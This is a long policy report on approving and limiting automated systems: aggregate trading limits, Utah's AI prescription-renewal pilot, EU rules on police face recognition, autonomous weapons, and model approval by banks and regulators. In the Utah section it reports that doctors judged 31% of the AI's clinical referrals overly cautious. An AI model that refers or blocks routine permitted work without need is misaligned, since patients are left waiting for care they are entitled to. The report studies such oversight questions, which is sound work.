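Suppose a small trading firm has $20 million of capital and an algorithm that buys 100 shares at a time for about $50 each, or $5,000 an order. The firm's checks reject any order above $50,000, any price more than 5% from the market, and any order that repeats an earlier one within a second. Then the algorithm stops recording its purchases. It keeps cycling through a list of 1,000 stocks at 500 orders a second, so it buys each stock once every two seconds, and every order passes all three checks. The firm can buy far more than it can afford because payment is due later.

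| Time since the fault began | Orders sent | Total bought | Loss if prices then fall 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 500 | $2.5 million | $50,000 |
| 10 seconds | 5,000 | $25 million | $500,000 |
| 1 minute | 30,000 | $150 million | $3 million |
| 10 minutes | 300,000 | $1.5 billion | $30 million |

After ten minutes, a 2% fall in prices would wipe out the firm. Tighter limits on each order would only slow this down. If the firm instead adds an aggregate limit of $25 million, its system sends an order only if:

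shares already held + open orders + this order ≤ $25 million

The system now rejects the 5,001st order, ten seconds after the fault began. If prices fall by 2%, the firm loses $500,000 and survives. Nobody had to predict this fault or work out which orders were mistakes.

Knight's unwanted purchases and sales came to $6.65 billion. If they had built up steadily over 45 minutes, they would have passed $100 million after about 40 seconds. As a rough estimate, at the same rate of loss, an enforced $100 million limit would have reduced the loss from $460 million to about $7 million.

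The limit has to apply to purchases and sales added together. Subtracting Knight's sales from its purchases would have given a position of only about $350 million, because mistaken sales of some stocks would have offset mistaken purchases of others.

A limit also has to be low enough to stop errors. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes how a Citigroup trader in 2022 meant to sell $58 million of shares but typed the figure into the wrong box, creating a basket of orders worth $444 billion in 349 stocks. One Citigroup control blocked any order above $2 billion, but the orders averaged about $1.3 billion. The trader's desk had no limit on the whole basket that a trader could not override, although the equivalent desk in New York had had one since 2013.

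Citigroup's software warned the trader with 711 messages in a single pop-up window, but only the first 18 lines were visible, and the trader overrode every warning that could be overridden. A final window showed the total of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". Other automatic blocks stopped or suspended most of the orders, but Citigroup still sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest fourteen minutes after placing the order. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the FCA fined it £27.8 million. The trader had approved this trade twice, so human approval is no substitute for an automatic limit on the total.

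### From shares to other actions

Knight's loss shows the value of a limit that works whatever the cause of the error, and that lesson applies to AI agents too. Such a limit would also help with the problem Salfeld-Nebgen conceded, that a harmful plan can be made up of steps that each pass, provided the harm adds up in something the limit measures. The loss is not evidence of how well AI agents make decisions, because Power Peg was an ordinary program that followed its code.

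Stock orders are unusually easy to measure. Each has a quantity and a price, so a program can convert them all to dollars and add them up. Payments are similar, so the company with 3,000 invoices could cap its agent's daily spending. But there is no obvious way to add up an agent's emails, deleted files and changes to who can open a folder. The company could limit the number of actions, as European firms limit messages and repeated executions. This would stop an agent stuck in a loop, but not one that sends a single email with the whole customer database attached, which could do more harm than ten thousand meeting reminders.

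The company could score each kind of action by the harm it might do and cap the total, but it would have to set the scores in advance, and the harm from an email depends on its contents and recipient. Even in trading, some harm is hard to recognise from a single order. The SEC lets brokers look for fraud and market manipulation after the trades, which may be acceptable when money can repair the damage. But if an agent emails the customer database to a stranger, the company can't count on getting it back.

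## Medicines, prescriptions and AI that prescribes

The harm from a dose of medicine may be impossible to undo, so governments control medicines at several points. In the United States, federal officials approve a drug, a state licenses the doctor, and the doctor's prescription permits a supply for one patient. Since 1951, federal law has also set a test for which drugs people can buy without a prescription. In January 2026, Utah announced that an AI system would start renewing prescriptions.

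### The drug, the doctor and the patient

Suppose a woman in rural Utah takes lisinopril for high blood pressure. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved lisinopril for this use because trials on groups of patients showed that its benefits outweighed its risks. The label warns that it can injure a fetus, but the FDA cannot know whether this woman is pregnant. Her doctor's state licence shows that the doctor has the training to ask. The prescription records the doctor's decision about her, and the pharmacist enforces that decision, since pharmacists normally can't hand over the tablets without a prescription.

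If a doctor authorizes a year of refills in January and a patient becomes pregnant in June, the pharmacy may keep supplying the drug. When the refills run out, someone can ask again about pregnancy before renewing the prescription.

### When a drug no longer needs a prescription

Before 1951, American manufacturers largely decided which drugs needed a prescription, so one company might sell a drug over the counter while another sold the same drug only by prescription. The Durham–Humphrey Amendment replaced this with a legal test. A drug needs a prescription if it is unsafe to use without a licensed practitioner's supervision because of its toxicity or other potential for harm, its method of use, or the other measures its use requires, such as blood tests. The law also barred pharmacists from refilling a prescription without the prescriber's authorization.

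The FDA can remove a drug's prescription requirement if it finds that the requirement is no longer necessary to protect public health and that people can use the drug safely and effectively by following the label. Manufacturers usually have to show that ordinary buyers understand the label, can tell whether the drug suits them, and take it correctly at home. In 1984 the FDA allowed 200-milligram ibuprofen tablets to be sold without a prescription but kept stronger ones on prescription. As with the FCC's treatment of weak transmitters, a limit built into the product reduces the harm a careless user can do.

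Under this procedure, regulators decide in advance when approval of a product can replace permission for each patient, and the standard is demanding. Low-dose lovastatin, a cholesterol drug, was safe enough for the right people, but the FDA repeatedly refused to let Merck sell it without a prescription, partly because too many people in trials misjudged from the label whether they should take it.

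Under a rule that took effect in 2025, the FDA can approve a non-prescription drug with an extra condition that each buyer must meet. The manufacturer must show that the label alone is not enough and that the condition makes up for it. For example, a buyer might have to answer questions in an app, which would block the sale if the answers showed that the drug was unsuitable. The app would then be authorizing each purchase, and no doctor would have to see the buyer.

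Doctors can also give permission for a whole class of patients. A *standing order* authorizes nurses or pharmacists to supply a treatment to anyone who meets stated criteria, though they still have to establish that each patient qualifies. Many states used standing orders for naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, before the FDA approved a non-prescription version in 2023.

### A bill that would let AI prescribe

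The Healthy Technology Act, which Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025, would amend the part of federal law that Durham–Humphrey created. It would count an AI system as a licensed practitioner if a state statute authorized the system to prescribe the drug and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorized it as a device.

The bill would therefore require two certifications of the AI but would not abolish prescriptions. The AI would still have to decide whether this woman should have lisinopril, as a licensed doctor does. The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee, and it had not become law by July 2026. That month, the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that state and federal law technically still barred AI from handling prescriptions. The bill will lapse, as a 2023 version did, if Congress does not pass it before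 the current term ends in early January 2027.

### How Utah's AI renews a prescription

Utah acted without waiting for Congress, through its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The state legislature had created the office, which can suspend state rules for a limited time so that a company can test an AI product. The company Doctronic signed the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) in October 2025, for an initial twelve months.

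The original list had 192 drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. Doctronic's AI can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but cannot start a new drug or change a dose. For the woman taking lisinopril, a renewal works as follows:

1. She proves her identity through an outside service and photographs her pill bottle.
2. The AI matches the name and dose, then checks Surescripts, a network that holds dispensing records, for a more recent prescription.
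3. It asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and blood tests.
4. It applies clinical guidelines and either sends the renewal to her pharmacy or refers her to a doctor.

The AI must refer a case if it is complex, if the information conflicts, or if the patient's condition suggests a problem with the drug. The patient can ask for a human doctor at any point, and a worried pharmacist can send the renewal to one of Doctronic's doctors.

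The list excludes controlled substances, injectable drugs, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The last exclusion is not strict, since the list includes metformin and some blood-pressure drugs even though the office notes in the same memorandum that kidney tests matter for them. The list also includes ibuprofen and the allergy drug loratadine, which anyone can buy in ordinary strengths at a supermarket.

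Utah has approved similar tests by other companies. In each, doctors first review every decision before the pharmacy receives it, later review decisions afterwards, and finally review only a sample.

| Company | What its AI may issue | Reviewed before issue | Then reviewed afterwards | Agreement with doctors needed to advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renewals of about 190 drugs | First 250 patients, in the original plan | Next 1,000 patients | No figure in the agreement |
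| Legion Health | Renewals of psychiatric drugs | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Over 98%, then over 99% |
| Nolla Health | First prescriptions and refills of acne creams | First 100 patients | Next 500 patients | At least 95%, with no missed "hard stops" |

A hard stop is a condition, such as pregnancy, that requires the AI to block the request or pass it to a person. Nolla's AI can choose only from treatments approved in advance, which limits the damage from a bad choice. Two doctors must independently approve each of its early prescriptions, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The Legion figures also come from that office, and the patient numbers for Nolla come from ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

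The office has since replaced Doctronic's single count of 250 prescriptions with a separate count of 250 for each group of medicines. It must also approve each group's move to the second phase. In the third phase, doctors would review 5–10% of renewals each month.

### What the early results show

In May 2026, Utah published results from the pilot's first five months, while doctors were still reviewing everything. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time. Doctors considered 31% of the AI's clinical referrals overly cautious.

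The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors and the sample was small, but the state has begun an independent evaluation. In an update about three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk in cases of disagreement as moderate at worst. An outside team had found weaknesses that a user trying to deceive the system could exploit, but the office thought its guardrails made harm to typical users unlikely.

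Doctronic's figures of 91% and 97% would both fall short of the 98% standard that Utah set for Legion. The shortfall may reflect the standard as much as the AI. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the state medical board, reports that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. If two competent doctors disagree on 9% of renewals, an AI could reach 98% agreement with a single reviewer only by luck.

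### The case for access

Supporters point first to patients who cannot get a prescription renewed. One supporter told Medical Economics (2026) that someone who can't see a doctor for three weeks may skip blood-pressure pills and risk a stroke. In its memorandum, the Utah office cites an estimate that about 22% of the state's adults have no primary care provider, and research that associates missed medication with roughly 125,000 American deaths a year.

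The AI can prevent only the part of this harm that comes from difficulty renewing prescriptions, and some patients stop taking their medicine because of cost or side effects. Utah also already lets pharmacists supply an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval, usually for up to 30 days, if the drug is not a controlled substance, the patient is taking it and the pharmacy has it on file. This class permission would cover many people who run out of pills while waiting for an appointment, but not those who have no doctor. At three months, the office had no robust evidence of benefit because it had scheduled most of the relevant measurements for later phases.

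A better argument is that the AI is consistent. Doctors covering for colleagues often approve refills from a queue without looking closely at each patient's recent tests, while the AI asks its questions and checks for drug interactions every time. However, if its questions miss something, they will miss it for every patient with the same problem. Boeing's mistaken assumptions about MCAS similarly affected the whole fleet.

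### Facts missing from the file

In April 2026, eleven of the fourteen members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. They had learned of the agreement only after it took effect. In a passage quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*, they argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical decision, because a patient who keeps refilling without one may stay on an outdated treatment for years. The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, which answered the immediate worry but not the objection to the later phases.

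The board's argument is strongest where the AI lacks part of the patient's history. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient collected, but it does not reliably show a new diagnosis of kidney disease, a pregnancy, or a hospital's decision to stop a drug whose prescription is still active.

The office replied in its memorandum that doctors in emergency departments and online clinics often lack the full record too. It conceded that this is not a complete defence, because an emergency doctor can at least examine the patient, and because a full record matters most in long-term illness. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or take a free video appointment, and that the company record the reason if they decline both. Requiring patients to do one or the other would have shut out some of the people the pilot was meant to help.

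Agreement with doctors is weak evidence on this question. Suppose the woman taking lisinopril is pregnant and doesn't mention it. The AI renews the drug, and a doctor who reads the same interview agrees, but the renewal is still dangerous. Fierce Healthcare reports that the reviewing doctors judged renewals on the information the AI had gathered, so even 100% agreement would not show that the AI had gathered enough.

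### Whose name is on the prescription

A licensed doctor's name appears on every renewal, either because the doctor approved it or because doctors set the protocol that the AI followed. The second arrangement is close to a standing order with the AI in the pharmacist's place, except that the AI also makes clinical judgements that a standing order would normally reduce to simple criteria.

The office tells the public that the named doctor is an accountable practitioner and that the licensing standards for such doctors are unchanged. But in the agreement with Doctronic, the state's licensing division promised not to enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct against a doctor who only lends a name to the AI's renewals and has no direct contact with the patient. An injured patient can still sue, but the licensing division has given up its main way of keeping that doctor attentive.

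The company's liability was also unclear at first. Doctronic stated in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May 2026 the office proposed removing the malpractice clause and exempting renewals from the cap. The office now reports that companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must either carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI or insure themselves.

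Federal law remains a problem because Utah can suspend only its own rules, as the law professor Sara Gerke pointed out to ASCO AI in Oncology in October. Gerke asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs FDA review, and whether an AI can lawfully prescribe at all. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in the renewal pilot, according to the Associated Press, but that doesn't amount to approving the system.

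### How many reviews would be enough

Doctronic's agreement gives no reason for choosing 250 patients. An AI that made one dangerous renewal in every 1,000 would have a 78% chance of making none in 250. As a rule of thumb, if reviewers find no failures in *n* cases, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, or 1.2% for 250 cases.

Whether 1.2% is acceptable depends on the drug. The cost rule for card payments also gives the rate of harmful renewals below which a review is no longer worthwhile. Suppose a doctor's review costs $5 and catches half of the harmful renewals. With invented but plausible losses, the numbers come out as follows:

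| Drug | Average loss from a harmful renewal | Highest rate at which to drop the review | Reviews needed with no harmful renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy tablet | $200 | 1 in 20 | 60 |
| Blood-pressure tablet | $20,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Blood thinner | $2 million | 1 in 200,000 | 600,000 |

Utah was right to start counting each group of medicines separately, since successful allergy renewals are weak evidence about blood thinners. But it still requires the same 250 reviews with no problems found in every group, which is plenty for allergy tablets and far too few for blood thinners.

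This calculation leaves out the harm of waiting. If reviewing first delays one patient in 1,000 long enough to cause the same $20,000 loss, each review costs an average of $20 more. The number needed for blood-pressure tablets then falls from 6,000 to 1,200, slightly fewer than the 1,250 patients in Doctronic's first two phases. The decision for medium-risk drugs therefore depends heavily on how much harm delay causes, which the pilot has not yet measured.

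These numbers also hold only if reviewers can recognise a harmful renewal. To find harmful renewals that weren't apparent from the interview, Utah would need to check a random sample of renewals against patients' full records and track what happened to the patients afterwards. The agreement requires Doctronic to report bad outcomes only when it becomes aware of them.

The reviews also need to cover the version of the system that will later act alone. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where it has been too cautious. That may well help patients, but earlier reviews would be weaker evidence about cases that the new version approves and the old one would have referred. The agreement does not require the count of reviews to start again after such a change.

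Sampling in the third phase would find rare mistakes slowly. If one renewal in 1,000 is dangerous, 20,000 renewals will include about 20 dangerous ones, and a 5% sample will contain only one of them on average. Sampling is better at revealing a general decline in quality.

Nobody is going to pay for 600,000 reviews for a blood thinner, so each renewal still needs some check, though it need not be a doctor reading an interview. In May the office proposed that Doctronic ask about bleeding, new medicines and planned surgery before every renewal of a blood thinner, and refer the patient to a doctor after any "yes". It also wanted a doctor's visit at about day 90, a doctor's review twice a year after that, and current laboratory results on file before the AI could release the drug. A program can check that those results exist and are recent, and they don't depend on the patient's memory.

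## Police face recognition and weapons: a system review and a decision for each use

Patients choose whether to ask Utah's AI for a refill, but police who connect face recognition to a station camera scan everyone who walks past, including many people they have no interest in. The EU's AI Act therefore provides for testing the system before its maker sells it and for getting permission from a judge or similar authority before each live search. The law of war has two similar duties for weapons.

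### What the police may search for

The Act restricts *remote biometric identification*, which means recognising people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. The non-binding *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* use a concert to illustrate when identification counts as real-time. Scanning visitors as they arrive does, but searching the recording afterwards to identify an offender does not.

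Under the amended AI Act, police may use real-time identification in public places only when it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. The first is to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. The second is to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life. The third is to look for suspects in listed crimes, which include murder and armed robbery but not shoplifting, if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

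### One missing girl

Suppose a thirteen-year-old girl disappears on a Tuesday afternoon. Messages on her tablet suggest that a man she met online plans to take her abroad by train. The police want cameras at the central station to compare every passing face with her photograph until Thursday afternoon. If all the Act's rules were already in force, the search would work as follows:

1. The national parliament has passed a law that allows such searches. The Act gives the police no power by itself, so without a national law the search is illegal.
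2. Before selling the system, the maker tests it against error thresholds that it set in advance. The test data must adequately represent the people whom the police will scan.
3. The police force assesses how its use of the system could affect people's rights, and registers the system in an EU database.
4. The police ask a judge, or an independent authority whose decision binds them, for permission. The judge may agree only if the evidence shows that the search is necessary and proportionate, and must limit the people, place and period to what is strictly necessary.
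5. On Wednesday evening the system flags a girl on platform 9. Two trained people separately compare the image with the photograph, and both confirm the match.
6. An officer goes to the platform and asks the girl her name. The police may not arrest the man beside her because of the match alone.
7. The police notify the data protection authority and the market surveillance authority, which supervises AI products.

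The national law and the maker's tests can serve for many searches, but the judge's permission covers only this one.

Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the police may not act on a match until two people have confirmed it, so they could not even send the officer to the platform. That is a serious problem if the girl's train leaves in four minutes. National or EU law may exempt police, border and asylum work from this requirement if legislators consider it disproportionate.

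The two-person check may also add less than it appears to. According to the explanatory text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, both people may work for the same organisation, and one of them may be the system's operator. Both would compare the same blurred image with the same photograph, so a close lookalike could easily fool them both. The girl's mother might help more than a third officer, because she could check which coat is missing at home and tell them what the girl is probably wearing.

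Now suppose the police learn of the plan at 11 p.m. and the last train leaves at 11:20. The European Commission's *Recital 35* lets them start without permission only if it is "effectively and objectively impossible" to get it first. They must keep the search to the minimum necessary and request permission within 24 hours, explaining why they did not ask earlier. If the judge refuses, they must stop at once and delete the images and results. But the 24-hour limit applies to the request, not the judge's answer. A twenty-minute search would be over before anyone reviewed it, and deleting the data would not undo an officer's visit to the wrong passenger.

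### When each duty applies

In July 2026 the EU postponed many of these duties. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) explains that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It moved the main requirements for remote biometric identification systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the change took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

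| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Permission for each real-time police search, including the 24-hour rule for urgent cases | 2 February 2025 |
| No decision with adverse legal effects based only on a real-time match | 2 February 2025 |
| Testing of the system before sale | 2 December 2027 |
| Confirmation of a match by two people | 2 December 2027 |
| Permission for police searches of recorded footage | 2 December 2027 |
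| Compliance by older systems that public authorities use | 2 August 2030 |

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives the date for the two-person check, and Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives the 2030 deadline.

Real-time police use of face recognition has required a rights assessment and registration since February 2025. But the article with the detailed rules on registration applied only from August 2026, and the one on rights assessments will apply from December 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that police forces were still waiting for the European Commission's template for the assessment.

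So in December 2026 the Act requires authorization for each live police search but does not yet require the system to pass its tests. This is the reverse of what companies usually want for AI agents. The drawback is that a judge who wants to know how often the system mistakes one girl for another must rely on whatever figures the police or the maker can supply.

For some systems this could continue until 2030. A maker that lawfully sells one unit before the new requirements apply may keep selling units of the same type and model without further certification, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A maker could therefore benefit from selling a single unit in November 2027. As in aviation, much depends on which changes count as significant.

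### Why accuracy is not enough

A police chief might reasonably ask why a judge should consider each search once a system has passed demanding tests, since the first hours matter so much when a child is missing.

The tests measure how often the system confuses one face with another. Whether this search is necessary depends on how much danger the girl is in and whether the police could find her some other way, perhaps by phoning the train's conductor. Whether it is proportionate depends on the harm she might suffer if they don't search, and on how the search affects everyone else at the station. Nobody could have known these facts about the search when the maker tested the system.

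Better accuracy can even make an unjustified search more harmful. Suppose the missing person is a woman who has left a violent husband, and he reports her disappearance. The European Commission notes in its guidelines that adults have a right to disappear. A perfect system could lead the police to her within the hour, when a poor one might have missed her. Cameras outside a political meeting may also frighten more people away if everyone knows that they identify faces correctly.

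Accuracy still bears on proportionality, because a false match can bring the police to an innocent person. But the number of false matches also depends on how widely the police search. Suppose that 60,000 people a day pass the station's cameras, and that the system wrongly matches one face in 100,000 to any given photograph. Over two days:

one photograph: 120,000 faces × 1 ÷ 100,000 = 1.2 false matches

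1,000 photographs: 120,000 faces × 1,000 ÷ 100,000 = 1,200 false matches

The system and its test results are the same in both cases. Two people can carefully check one or two false matches, but with 1,200 they would probably approve or dismiss matches at a glance. The judge can prevent this by limiting the search to the girl.

### How much a judge's permission protects

The judge in this example approves one search, and the police then scan 120,000 faces. This is a class permission, limited by person, place and time. It is partly why a human decision is practical, since a judge can think properly about one search but not about 120,000 comparisons. But the protection then depends on how narrowly the judge draws the limits. The Act sets no maximum number of passers-by, so if the police ask to scan every large station in the country for a month, the judge has to recognise that this is too much.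 The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the rule limiting a search to one specific person has an exception for terrorist threats.

Critics may also expect judges to approve nearly everything. The US court that hears requests for foreign-intelligence surveillance refused only 11 of almost 34,000 between 1979 and 2012. However, its presiding judge reported in 2013 that the court's questions had led to substantive changes in about 24% of the requests it handled over three months. Investigators who expect questions may also drop weak requests before a judge sees them. A high approval rate is therefore a reason to examine a court more closely, but it does not prove that the court's review is worthless.

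The Act requires national authorities to report each year how many requests judges decided and with what results, and the European Commission must publish combined figures. These figures could reveal a country where judges never refuse a request. They would be more useful if they also counted the requests that judges narrowed.

Urgent searches could become routine if officers find it easier to explain a search afterwards than to wake a judge. Separate figures for urgent cases would help expose this, but the Act does not expressly require them. A duty judge who answers the phone at night would probably help more, because the police could then rarely show that it was impossible to ask first.

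The police may also be able to avoid the stricter rules by waiting. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) stresses the distinction between live searches and searches of recordings. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, police searching recordings for a suspect will have up to 48 hours to request permission. They will not need permission to initially identify a potential suspect from objective facts directly linked to the offence. The guidelines treat a delay as significant at least once the person has probably left the scene. Waiting that long would defeat the purpose of the search for the girl, but it would matter much less if the police wanted to identify someone who broke a window during a demonstration. Searches of recordings must be linked to a crime, a threat of crime or a missing person, so the police could not lawfully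 identify the whole crowd just to find out who had come.

Some searches avoid judicial approval for a different reason. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that some countries treat the search for a missing person as an administrative matter when nobody suspects a crime. The ban on real-time police use then does not apply, and general data protection law governs the search instead, though people walking through the station would notice no difference.

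### Weapons and attacks

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, separates the review of a weapon from the decision to use it. Under Article 36, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Under Article 57, those who plan or decide on each attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage, and must call off the attack if this becomes apparent later. An accurate missile can pass the review, but firing it at a bridge while a school bus is crossing may still be unlawful.

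The treaty does not let the review replace these precautions. Autonomous weapons, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action, and the dispute over them is largely about when a person has to make the decision. Suppose a commander launches a drone at noon to destroy enemy radar vehicles anywhere in a twenty-kilometre square over the next two hours. At 1:30 it finds one parked beside a field clinic set up after noon. The commander approved a class of targets but could not have weighed the harm to the clinic.

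A person who had to approve each target might see the clinic and would be answerable for the decision. But a ship's defences may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, and an enemy can jam the link to a remote operator. An operator who has to approve a target every twenty seconds may also stop looking carefully.

American policy does not require a person to approve each target. The Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, as revised in 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which a commander can exercise by deciding when and where to launch. Senior officials must also review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces receive them. The International Committee of the Red Cross proposes tighter rules. It would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and limit the rest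 by type of target, area, duration and scale of use. These limits resemble those a European judge must set for a face search. If the commander's drone had only ten minutes to search an area under observation, a clinic would be much less likely to appear there unnoticed.

Governments met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to discuss a possible agreement on autonomous weapons, as *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* (Travers, 2026) had said they would. Midway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The conference nevertheless ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to American and Russian opposition, while *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc,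 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations. The 128 countries involved will keep talking until 2028. Until then, states that have joined Additional Protocol I must still take precautions in each attack, but they can continue to disagree about whether a particular precaution, such as launching the drone at noon, was enough.

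## Approving a model for a use or for release

Most rules for AI models concern a one-time decision made before anyone uses the model, whereas European police need permission for each live face search. A bank decides whether it may use a model for a particular purpose, such as scoring loan applications. Governments have begun to take the power to decide whether a developer may release a model. Both decisions are certifications, and they can prevent some harms that checks on individual actions would miss.

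### How banks approve models

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance, usually called SR 11-7, on banks' models. It addressed the risk that a bank loses money because its model is wrong or because somebody uses a good model for the wrong job.

Suppose a bank builds a model that estimates how likely a credit-card applicant is to default. Under the 2011 guidance, approval worked roughly as follows:

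1. The developers wrote down the model's purpose, theory, data and known weaknesses.
2. People with no stake in the model's success examined it. They needed enough expertise to find faults and enough standing to make the developers fix them, which the guidance called "effective challenge".
3. The bank approved the model for card applications and entered that use in an inventory.
4. Once the model was in service, the bank compared its estimates with what borrowers did.

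The approval didn't cover using the same model later to score small-business loans. Much of the approval's value came from comparing the model's predictions with what real borrowers did. If the model gives each of 5,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default, the bank expects about 100 defaults. If 160 default, bad luck is unlikely to explain the difference, and the bank has to adjust the model, restrict it or stop using it.

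Many banks let a validated model decide ordinary card applications without a loan officer. Approving the model replaces a human decision on each application, much as a low fraud rate lets European payment providers skip the customer's confirmation. But ordinary software still caps each customer's credit, and the bank eventually learns who failed to repay. A company whose agent pays for forty chairs that were never delivered won't learn of the error unless someone checks the delivery.

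On 17 April 2026, the agencies replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the OCC also issued. Under the new definition in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a "model" is a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into numerical estimates. It excludes simple arithmetic and software that only follows fixed rules. The agencies also excluded generative and agentic AI, which they called "novel and rapidly evolving".

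If a bank uses an agent to pay invoices, the guidance therefore covers neither part of its system. It excludes the agent as agentic AI, and it excludes the program that compares each invoice with the receiving report because that program follows fixed rules. Excluding the agent makes some sense, since a bank validates a model largely by comparing its estimates with results, and an agent that sends payments may produce no estimate to compare.

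Despite the exclusion, agents remain subject to the general expectations for managing risk at banks, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. The new guidance is not enforceable even for the models it covers, and the agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with over $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will still criticise a bank if poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law (KPMG, 2026). But an opinion article in American Banker complains that bankers must work out for themselves what this means for agents. In April the agencies said they would soon ask the public about banks' use of AI, including agents.

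### Powers over release

In December 2026, no US federal law required a developer to get approval before releasing a model. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three proposals in Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The EU already has its own regulatory powers.

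| Proposal or law | Status in December 2026 | Power over release | What else it would do or does |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Proposal | The government may block a dangerous model | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Proposal | The developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model | Also lets the government block dangerous models |
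| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | The government may block a dangerous model | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies, makes developers liable for models' unintended actions against third parties, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| EU AI Act | In force | The European Commission may restrict a model's access to the market | Lets the Commission evaluate models and fine their providers |

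The MONITOR Act comes closest to an aircraft type certificate. Under it, a regulator who can't tell whether a model is safe can withhold approval. If the regulator has only a power to block, the developer can release the model unless the regulator acts, so uncertainty about safety favours release. A bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would have favoured release even more. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, considered the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others.

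Requiring approval can also delay useful models. If a regulator is blamed for approving a harmful model but not for delaying a useful one by a year, it will probably be too cautious. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also take 18 months to apply.

The EU lets developers release general-purpose models without prior approval. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and it requires developers of such models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month.

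### What a check on actions would miss

Suppose a model can explain how to make a dangerous virus more contagious. It can do this in a chat without calling any tool, so an enforcement point that guards payments or files would not stop it. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can filter the answers, though someone has to test the filter. If the developer instead publishes the model's parameters, anyone can run it without the filter and nobody can recall the copies, so the decision to release is the last chance to prevent the harm. Salfeld-Nebgen's proposal to govern actions and not the agent does not address this case, because the dangerous action happens in somebody else's laboratory.

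Text can also do harm on a smaller scale. A chatbot that persuades a user to stop taking a heart drug has taken no action in this report's sense, but testers can pose as thousands of patients before release to find out how often it gives such advice.

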